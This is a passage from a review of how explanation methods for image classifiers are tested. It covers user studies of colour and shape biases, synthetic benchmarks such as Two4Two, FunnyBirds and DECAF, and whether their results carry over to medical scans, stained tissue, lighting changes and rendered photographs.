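In all three groups, many participants expected a relevant feature to fit every image. One person in the grid group rejected colour because there were both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others thought in terms of probability. One participant in the counterfactual group noted that Peekies were more likely to be blue, though not always, and that colour might still help the classifier somewhat.

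Looking for a rule without exceptions works for the legs, which separate nearly all of the animals, but not for colour, which only makes one kind of animal more likely. Even someone who understands this may not see the pattern in a small grid. Suppose each animal has a 60% chance of being red in one column and a 40% chance in the other. With ten images per column, as in the study, the first column has no more red animals than the second in about a quarter of grids. With 40 images per column, this happens in only about 4% of grids. But a larger grid requires more attention, and the team had found in pilot studies that participants' attention was limited.

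Counterfactuals avoid this problem by showing the same animal in several colours, so people have fewer exceptions to explain away. For the grid, a researcher could instead show pairs of animals with identical legs and different colours, along with the classifier's score for each. This would require a generator and would amount to showing people the intervention itself.

The grid contained a clue to the colour bias. Some participants were confused when the classifier was "unsure" about an animal whose legs clearly belonged to one species. Something other than the legs must have affected the score, possibly colour.

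### Faint changes in the background

The classifier generated the counterfactuals itself, by running its calculations backwards to turn an altered code into an image. This avoided errors that a separate image model might have added, but the background still changed slightly along many rows.

To measure this, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to read the factor values from an image. They trained it on an unbiased version of the dataset, so training did not reward inferring one factor from another. Its readings were almost exact, with a typical error of about 0.01 for the background, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. They then applied it to each series of counterfactuals and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest value of each factor. On average, leg position changed by 0.662, block shape by 0.624, animal colour by 0.440 and background colour by 0.045.

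The change in the background was about a tenth as large as the change in animal colour, but some people noticed it. In their written answers, 29 participants reported no change in the background and called it irrelevant. Another 21 saw a change. Nine of them thought it was too slight to matter, and the other 12 concluded that the background mattered. These 12 gave nearly all of the wrong answers about the background in this group.

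The measurements also show that the counterfactuals changed block shape more than animal colour, although redrawing the animals had shown that colour affected the classifier more. Perhaps this is because shape was closely tied to leg position in the training images. Someone who judged importance by the size of the visible change would rank the two factors in the wrong order but still answer both yes-or-no questions correctly.

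Sixt and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals should alter only relevant factors. Delzer and Bender want each counterfactual to change a single concept, and to change it enough for people to notice. Until methods do this, researchers could print the measured change in each factor beside the images, so readers don't have to judge faint differences by eye.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* uses a simulated user instead of human participants, and argues that this is reproducible and doesn't reward explanations merely for matching people's expectations. This is a good test of whether the counterfactuals contain useful information. But a simulated user with perfect knowledge won't mistake a faint background change for a cue, or rule out colour because of one blue Stretchy, so it can't replace a study of human readers.

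### How far the results extend

Sixt and colleagues built overlapping features into the Two4Two animals. They argue that a method that does badly on these images would probably also do badly on photographs in which features overlap, as race and gender do in pictures of faces. This is reasonable as a warning about failures, but success on Two4Two doesn't imply that a method will work on photographs.

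The result also comes from a single configuration, with one colour bias and one shape bias, and a more conspicuous colour might have been easier to find. Participants answered only yes or no, so their answers couldn't show whether they knew how much each factor mattered. They had academic degrees but were mostly not specialists in machine learning, and an engineer used to imperfect correlations might get more out of the grid.

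The study also did not determine the best way to display each method. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested interactive heatmaps, concepts and example-based explanations with 24 people on a bird identification task. Interactivity gave people more control and helped them find relevant information quickly, but their task was not to find a bias.

### When nobody names the bias

Participants in the Two4Two study had a list of five factors to consider, including colour. A user who examines a new classifier has no such list. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters by asking 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers and warning only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before.

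The team planted shortcuts and confirmed that the classifiers used them. It counted a classifier as biased if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Sound, no warning | Biased, no warning | Sound, warning | Biased, warning |
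|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the biased classifiers, and only when given a warning. The warning also lowered the median rating of sound classifiers from 4 to 3 in the predictions-only and TCAV groups. In the TCAV group, ratings fell by one point for both sound and biased classifiers, so the warning may have made these people more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the classifiers apart.

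The explanations may have had some effect even without a warning, since the median fell from 4 to 3 for heatmaps and TCAV but stayed at 4 for predictions alone. People in the Two4Two pilots approved classifiers they knew were biased, so a recommendation doesn't reliably show whether someone found the bias. To separate finding the bias from rejecting the classifier, a study could ask participants what they thought the classifier used before asking whether they would recommend it.

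*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It bases this on how much the explanations of biased and unbiased classifiers differ. People need such a difference to detect a shortcut, but they may still miss the shortcut when they see only one classifier.

Studies that describe shortcuts to participants in advance test an easier skill. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read about a wolf classifier that relied on snow and then marked concepts that looked irrelevant to the task. This is a sensible way to get help repairing a classifier, but it doesn't show whether people would have suspected a shortcut on their own.

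*Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025), the later study closest to testing for a colour bias, used synthetic faces. One face-recognition network was trained on balanced data and two on biased data, one in which light-skinned faces appeared only from the front and one in which dark-skinned faces did. Skin colour and pose involve the same pixels, as colour and length do in a bar. Forty people compared heatmaps from the fair network with heatmaps from a biased one. When dark-skinned faces had been restricted to the frontal pose, participants chose the fair network 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When light-skinned faces had been restricted, they chose the biased network 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Each person made 32 comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests if the test treated every choice as independent. Even so, there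 was no sign that the heatmaps helped participants identify the fair network.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that reports experiments with 1,150 people, found that people who saw uninformative heatmaps became worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who saw no heatmaps. A new method that is compared only with uninformative heatmaps can therefore look useful even if it is no better than showing nothing. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found that heatmaps sometimes helped people, but quite often made no difference or even made their performance worse.

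Measuring people's trust is a poor substitute for measuring whether they found the bias. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied charts that explain classifiers of tabular data. Charts that were easier to understand tended to make people perceive more bias, which lowered their trust. When a classifier is biased, a fall in trust may therefore mean that the explanation helped people notice the bias.

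### Showing people new colours

No user study seems to have tested whether people can use explanations to predict or recognise a failure under colour shift. The closest is *Debiased-CAM* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022). In simulations, they found that Grad-CAM heatmaps changed more as they shifted the colour temperature of photographs further, but both of their experiments with people used blurred images.

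As a remedy, they trained a network on distorted images so that its heatmaps resembled those of an ordinary network on the clean originals. With weak blur, participants labelled 18.2% of images wrongly when shown the ordinary heatmaps and 9.5% when shown the corrected ones. People also rated the corrected heatmaps as more truthful, mainly because they highlighted the object named in the label.

These ratings measure how plausible the heatmaps look. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the ordinary heatmap shows which parts of the distorted image the ordinary network relies on. If that network relies on the wrong part of a recoloured photograph, a user who wants to find the fault needs to see the ordinary heatmap, however ugly, because the corrected one comes from a different network.

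A test with coloured bars could use two classifiers, one that relies on colour and one that uses only length. One group of participants would study explanations made on red and green bars, then say whether each classifier would still work on blue and purple ones. A second group would see explanations made on the blue and purple bars and say which factors mattered there. The researcher would check the second group's answers against interventions within that palette. Both groups would need a baseline of images sorted by the classifier's output. The main score would be how much more often people suspected colour in the classifier that used it than in the one that didn't.

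## What the results say about classifiers of real photographs

A researcher who has tested an explanation method on coloured bars usually wants to know whether to use it on photographs. If someone has measured what the classifier of synthetic images used, the test can reliably show whether the method explained that classifier correctly. To trust or distrust its explanation for a particular photograph on the basis of that test, the researcher must also assume that the method would do about as well on other images and other classifiers, which is the weak part of the argument.

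### Failing is more informative than passing

The strongest argument for synthetic tests comes from methods that fail them. In a BARS test using images with one bar, two colours and no clutter, TCAV gave colour the highest possible score for a network that ignored colour. This doesn't prove that TCAV will fail on photographs, but photographs are harder, so anyone who wants to use it on them needs a separate reason to trust it. Sixt and colleagues make the same argument about Two4Two.

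Some failures come from a peculiarity of the test. For example, Integrated Gradients' blind spot for black pixels matters a lot for bars on a black background but less for photographs, which have few purely black pixels.

We learn less from a pass, because photographs add difficulties that a drawing program leaves out. For one, nobody has a list of the factors. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, describe classifiers that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many of the training images were taken after treatment and show a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Other networks have learned to use the cables of a heart monitor. Boland and colleagues consider such sources of bias too numerous and too entangled to identify in advance. The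 drain also isn't a separate factor like a bar's colour, because it changes the state of the lung. There is therefore no single correct picture of the same patient without the drain.

Classifiers can also use cues that people can't see. Networks can predict a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) tests for such shortcuts by comparing three networks: the suspected one, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. The method divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by average importance for each network. If the suspected network's ranking resembles that of the sex network, it may be using the same cue. Nobody has to name the cue, but the test needs sex labels and compares only the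 locations of important regions. In one experiment, on celebrity photographs, the task is hair colour and the suspected shortcut is gender, so two networks could both rely on the hair for different reasons.

Heatmap accuracy also varies with network size. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, scored heatmaps on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They cut each photograph into 16 patches, blanked one patch at a time, and recorded how far the network's score for the correct class fell. A heatmap is good if it ranks the patches in the same order. They first trained the networks further on images with blanked patches so that blanks would be familiar. Heatmaps became less accurate as networks of the same type grew from 18 to 152 layers, and across all the networks tested, higher classification accuracy tended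 to go with worse heatmaps. A method that passes a synthetic test, which typically uses a small network, may therefore do worse on the larger network someone wants to use.

A more certain answer key can make the results less applicable to classifiers of real photographs. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that an answer key derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only for a handcrafted network, because many different networks can fit the same data equally well. But handcrafted networks are the least like the ones people use. Measuring how a trained network responds to interventions seems a better compromise.

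Finally, a method can pass because the test happens to suit it. *Feature salience* (2026) reports an experiment on images with a translucent watermark that depended on the class, was random, or was absent. The heatmaps behaved much like edge detectors. They also gave the watermark much less importance when the pixel values were inverted so that small numbers stood for bright pixels, although this leaves the information in the picture unchanged. A heatmap that highlights a bright planted cue may therefore be responding to its brightness. Anyone testing bright bars on black can check for this by inverting the pixel values, training again, and confirming by intervention that the new network relies on the same factor. If it does, the heatmap's score should stay about the same.

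### Sixteen tests and no agreed winner

If synthetic tests measured a general quality of explanation methods, their results should at least agree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked this in their review of February 2026, which covers sixteen test designs for images and 32 explanation methods. The best method differed between tests, and some tests had no winner. The review does note some agreement, in that certain methods never came first in any test.

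The disagreement is less serious than it sounds. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM were the most widely tested methods, and each appeared in only 11 of the 16 designs. Thirteen methods appeared in just one. Tests that compare different methods will often have different winners, and a method tested once could come first only once. The designs also use different criteria. Some require the heatmap to cover a marked object, while others specify the relative importance or the sign of each part.

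So the review undermines the claim that a method is "the most faithful" because it scored highest on one of these tests. It doesn't show that any particular test is wrong, or that all explanation methods are equally bad. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the results depend on the network and the dataset, which is reasonable, but the review can't separate those influences from the choice of score.

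Even if the results had fully agreed, they would not have settled the colour question. Thirteen of the sixteen designs score a heatmap by its location, which is the same whether the classifier uses a bar's colour or its length. Twelve rely on the assumption that a classifier trained to recognise an element uses that element. Only FunnyBirds, the set of invented birds with removable parts, has an answer key obtained by changing the images and observing how the classifier responded.

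Only five of the sixteen tests can run on a user's own images, and all five use real photographs. Most of them use mosaics, in which the researcher arranges, say, two cats and two dogs in a grid and checks how much of the heatmap for "cat" falls on the cats. One mosaic test, Focus, needs no retraining, so it can assess the exact classifier someone plans to use. However, its answer key doesn't identify what within the cat mattered to the classifier.

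### Whether rankings carry over

Hesse and colleagues tested 19 heatmap methods and variants on synthetic images from FunnyBirds and photographs from ImageNet, using the same type of network for both. The rank correlation between their published scores on the two datasets is about 0.67, so methods that did well on the synthetic birds tended to do well on photographs. The same two entries scored worst on both datasets, and both used SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image.

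The best setting for Integrated Gradients did not carry over to photographs, however. The method worked better with a black reference on FunnyBirds and with random pixel values on ImageNet, so a researcher who tuned it on FunnyBirds would have chosen the worse reference for ImageNet.

The differences between methods on FunnyBirds were also small. Hesse and colleagues define the FunnyBirds score as ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the heatmap's ordering of the bird's parts and the true ordering. The scores ran from 0.479 to 0.587, so ρ ran from −0.04 to 0.17. The best of the 19 entries on ImageNet reached 0.255.

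Transfer looks much worse in a newer comparison, *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), which tested heatmap methods on both datasets with three types of network. The table gives average rank correlations with the measured importance of bird parts or photograph patches.

| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| RISE, random reference | 0.294 | 0.111 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
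| GradientSHAP | 0.226 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.019 | 0.098 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.045 | −0.015 |

The rankings in the two columns correlate at only about 0.2, and nearly all the agreement comes from the two methods at the bottom. Without those two, one ranking is almost the reverse of the other. DeepLIFT is sixth of eight on the synthetic birds and first on the photographs, so a mediocre result on synthetic images is a poor reason to rule a method out.

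Two comparisons of ImageNet and FunnyBirds produced very different results. The five methods that appear in both studies rank in nearly the same order on ImageNet, but not on FunnyBirds. The main cause is probably the way each study altered the bird. Hesse and colleagues measured a part's importance by removing it, whereas Lei You filled in the part or replaced its texture. The choice of networks may also have contributed.

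Another result from *DECAF* supports the same conclusion. One very simple method explains a FunnyBirds image by removing each part in turn and reporting how much the network's output changes. With synthetic images in both cases, it scored 0.91 against an answer key also made by removing parts, but 0.32 against one made by filling them in or re-texturing them.

The choice of test also affects the ranking of explanation methods when all the images are photographs. Hesse and colleagues scored their 19 entries on ImageNet with both their own single-patch test and a common test that deletes more and more of each photograph. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.37. For these methods, the single-patch ranking agreed more closely with the ranking from a test on synthetic birds that also removed one piece at a time.

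If colour changes are what matter in use, the test should therefore change colour. None of these comparisons recoloured anything, so even the favourable 0.67 is evidence only about deletion. A method's rank in these comparisons may not predict how well it shows that a network relied on red.

Lei You also applied one measure to a colour shortcut in synthetic images and then to a background shortcut in photographs. The measure compares a network's outputs for two versions of a picture as both are gradually revealed from the same blurred image. The part called "evidence" counts output differences that point the same way as the final difference. In 3D Shapes, the wall's colour was the shortcut for recognising the object's shape. Across 52 saved versions of the networks, evidence for the wall minus evidence for the shape had a correlation of 0.94 with the accuracy lost when the link between wall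 colour and shape was reversed.

The photographs came from ImageNet-9, which offers the same foreground objects on different backgrounds. Across 72 networks, 93% of the time the measure ranked a case in which the new background clearly disrupted the prediction above one in which it didn't. This is good evidence that the measure carried over to photographs. But comparing the network's final outputs on the two photographs did better, at 96%, as expected, since that comparison also defines the outcome. If a researcher can swap the factor in a photograph, this comparison may be enough.

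### Known artefacts in medical images

Partly synthetic tests keep a real image and control one thing in it. Rane and colleagues used one as the middle stage between their ToyBrains images and real brain scans. They inserted a microscope lens into 0 to 90% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs and trained ten networks. The first network never saw the lens in training, so the correct importance of the lens for its predictions is zero.

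The ICON paper compares its method with concept vectors and linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the network's intermediate values. ICON divides the variation in those values among all the concepts and the label together, so that a concept doesn't score highly merely because it occurs alongside something else. When the lens and melanoma were correlated in the audit images, the linear probe gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and the concept vectors also gave it high scores. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. Across the ten networks, ICON's figure for the lens in the final output rose from about zero to 43% as the planted link grew stronger.

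ToyBrains had already shown that the importance the probe assigns to irrelevant concepts grows by a factor of 8 to 12 as their correlation with relevant concepts rises from 0 to 0.6. TCAV showed the same kind of error on BARS. The same error, with the same apparent cause, therefore recurs in toy images and in photographs of skin, which supports arguing from failure better than any ranking does.

The brain scans have no ground truth to check the explanations against. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON identified sex as a shortcut, and the team used independent checks to decide between ICON and the probe where they disagreed. This is sensible, though the same team designed the method and chose all three stages.

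Inserting an artefact into real photographs keeps their texture and the variation between patients, but the artefact is the only thing the researcher knows for certain. A network that never saw the lens may still have used rulers, plasters or pen marks, all of which occur in the original photographs. The lens is also a visible object with its own location, so it is more like the copyright tag than the colour of a bar. Boland and colleagues added both local and spread-out artefacts to medical images and found that the two kinds affect different layers of a network. Tests of colour should therefore include a spread-out artefact, such as a slight tint over the whole photograph.

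### Edited photographs

Editing software can add a realistic feature instead of a foreign object. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and is meant to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged. Comparing a classifier's outputs on the original and edited X-rays can then show whether a classifier for one disease reacts to signs of another.

The editor is the weak point, because a learned image model may also change things that usually accompany the requested feature. *RoentMod* therefore modified 100 scans without any known disease, and radiologists recorded whether they saw a condition that nobody had requested. It also measured how closely each edited scan resembled its original, and compared this with the resemblance between a real scan and an edited scan of a different person, and between a real scan and a real follow-up scan of the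 same person, who had developed the disease in the meantime. Tests that recolour photographs need a similar check. If an editor that turns a red car blue also makes it look like a different model of car, the classifier may be reacting to that change instead of the colour.

Simpler edits, such as the hue shifts that Zhou and colleagues added to bird photographs, are easier to verify. But the random labels in that experiment removed the ordinary classification task, so colour did not compete with shape as a cue. That competition makes shortcuts hard to detect in practice.

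### Photorealistic rendering

Game engines allow a researcher to control every factor and still produce images that resemble photographs. Gutbier (2025), in *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, rendered 28 object models from seven ImageNet classes with every combination of background, material, light colour, camera position and fog, which gave 86,016 images. The classifiers had been trained on photographs, so Gutbier could test networks that people already use.

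The best network classified 37.5% of the images correctly. Accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the easiest and hardest materials, and by 10 points between backgrounds. Fog improved accuracy, presumably by hiding clutter.

We can't tell from these numbers how much the networks rely on colour in photographs, because changing the material changes colour, texture and shininess at once. The rendered images, and many of the combinations in them, are also unlike the photographs used to train the networks. PUG-ImageNet, an earlier rendered collection that Gutbier describes, covers 151 classes and varies one factor at a time. The network Swin was 83.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 40.1% on the images with varied textures and 19.1% on those with varied light. Another network, a vision transformer, was slightly more accurate on the photographs (84.3%) but scored only 28.5%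 and 4.1% on the same two sets. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to which network would be more accurate in unusual light.

Both projects tested classifiers, not explanations. Adding tests of explanations would be fairly easy, because the engine can render the same car in red and in blue, so the effect of the colour can be measured. This would be the closest to an ideal test for colour in realistic scenes. It would still need a baseline of plain, typical renderings to measure how much the rendering alone lowers accuracy.

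### Stains, lamps and skin

A new-palette shift changes the hue of one object and leaves everything else alone, which real colour shifts rarely do.

Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue with dyes before photographing it. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images with training data from three hospitals and test data from a fourth. A standard classifier was right on 95.2% of new images from the training hospitals and 78.3% of those from the fourth. Li, Kumar and Pathak also trained an image model that can represent each class, and used it to pick the class under which each image was most probable. The accuracy of this method fell less, from 98.3% to 90.8%.

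A stain absorbs light, so doubling the dye squares the fraction of light that gets through in each colour channel. A pink spot that lets through (0.8, 0.5, 0.7) of the red, green and blue light becomes (0.64, 0.25, 0.49). Its hue moves by only about 3 degrees, but its saturation rises from 38% to 61% and it gets darker, so rotating the hue of a bar would imitate this poorly. Changing the proportions of the dyes would shift the hue as well.

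The fourth hospital may also differ in its patients and how it collects samples, so colour may not account for the whole loss of 17 points. To test this, a researcher could recolour images from the familiar hospitals to match the fourth hospital's stain. If accuracy on these images fell to about 78%, colour alone would be enough to explain the loss, but if it stayed near 95%, something else would have caused it. As a control, the researcher should also use the same software to recolour images from one familiar hospital to match another. As with the bars, a drop in accuracy still would not show whether the network had relied on the old stain as a cue or just could not recognise cells in the new one.

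Lighting also differs from a palette change because a lamp affects the whole scene. To a first approximation, it multiplies each colour channel by a fixed factor. A warm lamp might have the factors (1, 0.8, 0.5). Under this lamp, a pure red bar stays the same, and a pure blue one keeps its hue but loses half its light. The purple bar, (0.5, 0, 1), becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5), a shift of 30 degrees towards red. A black background doesn't change, so the picture contains no evidence of the lamp. In a photograph, a grey road or a white wall would take on the lamp's tint, and a network could use that to correct for the light. Cameras make a similar correction automatically, so the recorded colour of a car can depend on what is behind it. A generator can imitate lamps only if it draws a background that reflects light.

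Skin tone is harder to treat as a palette. It varies largely in lightness, so changing it also changes how clearly a mole stands out from the surrounding skin. In collected photographs, it may also correlate with the clinic, the camera and the diagnosis. Rodrigues and colleagues could link skin colour to pose because their faces were synthetic. A network that does badly on dark-skinned patients may have learned such a link, but it may also have seen too few of these patients to recognise the disease on them. These two faults need different remedies, and a test with planted links checks only for the first.

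### Models that explain themselves in words

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in text, so they can also explain their answers. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on rendered images. The full set of 5,500 images shows 500 scenes, each in one correct version and ten with a physical fault, such as a missing shadow or a floating object. The team kept 1,650 images for testing. The models had to name the fault, mark its location and explain it.

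The team could produce the same kind of fault in more than one way. For example, a shadow can point the wrong way because the program moved the lamp or because it pasted in a shadow from another rendering. One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was trained on images that used one procedure for each fault. Its score for naming the fault, averaged over the eleven labels, was 64.0% on new scenes of the same kind. It fell to 52.4% with unfamiliar objects, materials and lighting, and to 40.8% when an unfamiliar procedure had produced the faults. The share of correct explanations fell from 77.4% to 58.9%. So the model had partly learned the traces that a particular procedure leaves.

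Bars could have the same problem, because a network trained and tested on the output of one drawing program may depend on how that program blends edges. Redrawing the images with the same program would not reveal this. A useful extra test would be to draw the same lists of factor values with a second program that renders them differently.

The model also did badly on images from outside the renderer. Its boxes overlapped the right region by 22.7% on PICABench, a collection of edited images, compared with 60.5% on the standard rendered scenes. Training on 20,000 additional examples from a related collection raised the PICABench overlap to 34.8%.

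These explanation scores measure whether an explanation is true of the image, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. An explanation that a shadow is missing counts as correct if the shadow is missing, even if the model's answer depended on something else, such as a faint outline left by the editing. Testing faithfulness would require removing the outline and checking whether the answer changed. All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the drop may be different for the leading commercial models.

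*Trick-or-Treat* (2026) uses controlled changes to test medical models that take several images at once. It pairs a fixed, real X-ray with generated photographs of the outside of the body that differ in one narrow respect, so any change in the model's answer must come from the photograph. The same design would work for testing colour, for instance with two photographs of a rash that differ only in the tint of the light.

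### Questions to ask of a paper

A reader who meets an argument from synthetic images to real use can ask:

- Did the researchers measure what the trained classifier used, or did they infer it from how they built the data?
- Does the paper conclude that a method is unreliable because it failed, or that it is reliable because it passed?
- Did the test recolour things or delete them, and which of the two resembles the change expected in use?
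- How did the method score on a classifier that never saw the shortcut, and how did an edge detector score on the same images?
- Did the researchers choose the method's settings, such as the reference image, on the synthetic images alone?
- How close is the tested classifier to the real one in size, type and training data?
- Is there at least one result on real images in which something is known for certain, such as an inserted artefact?
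- If the paper reports a real colour shift, what else changed along with the colour?
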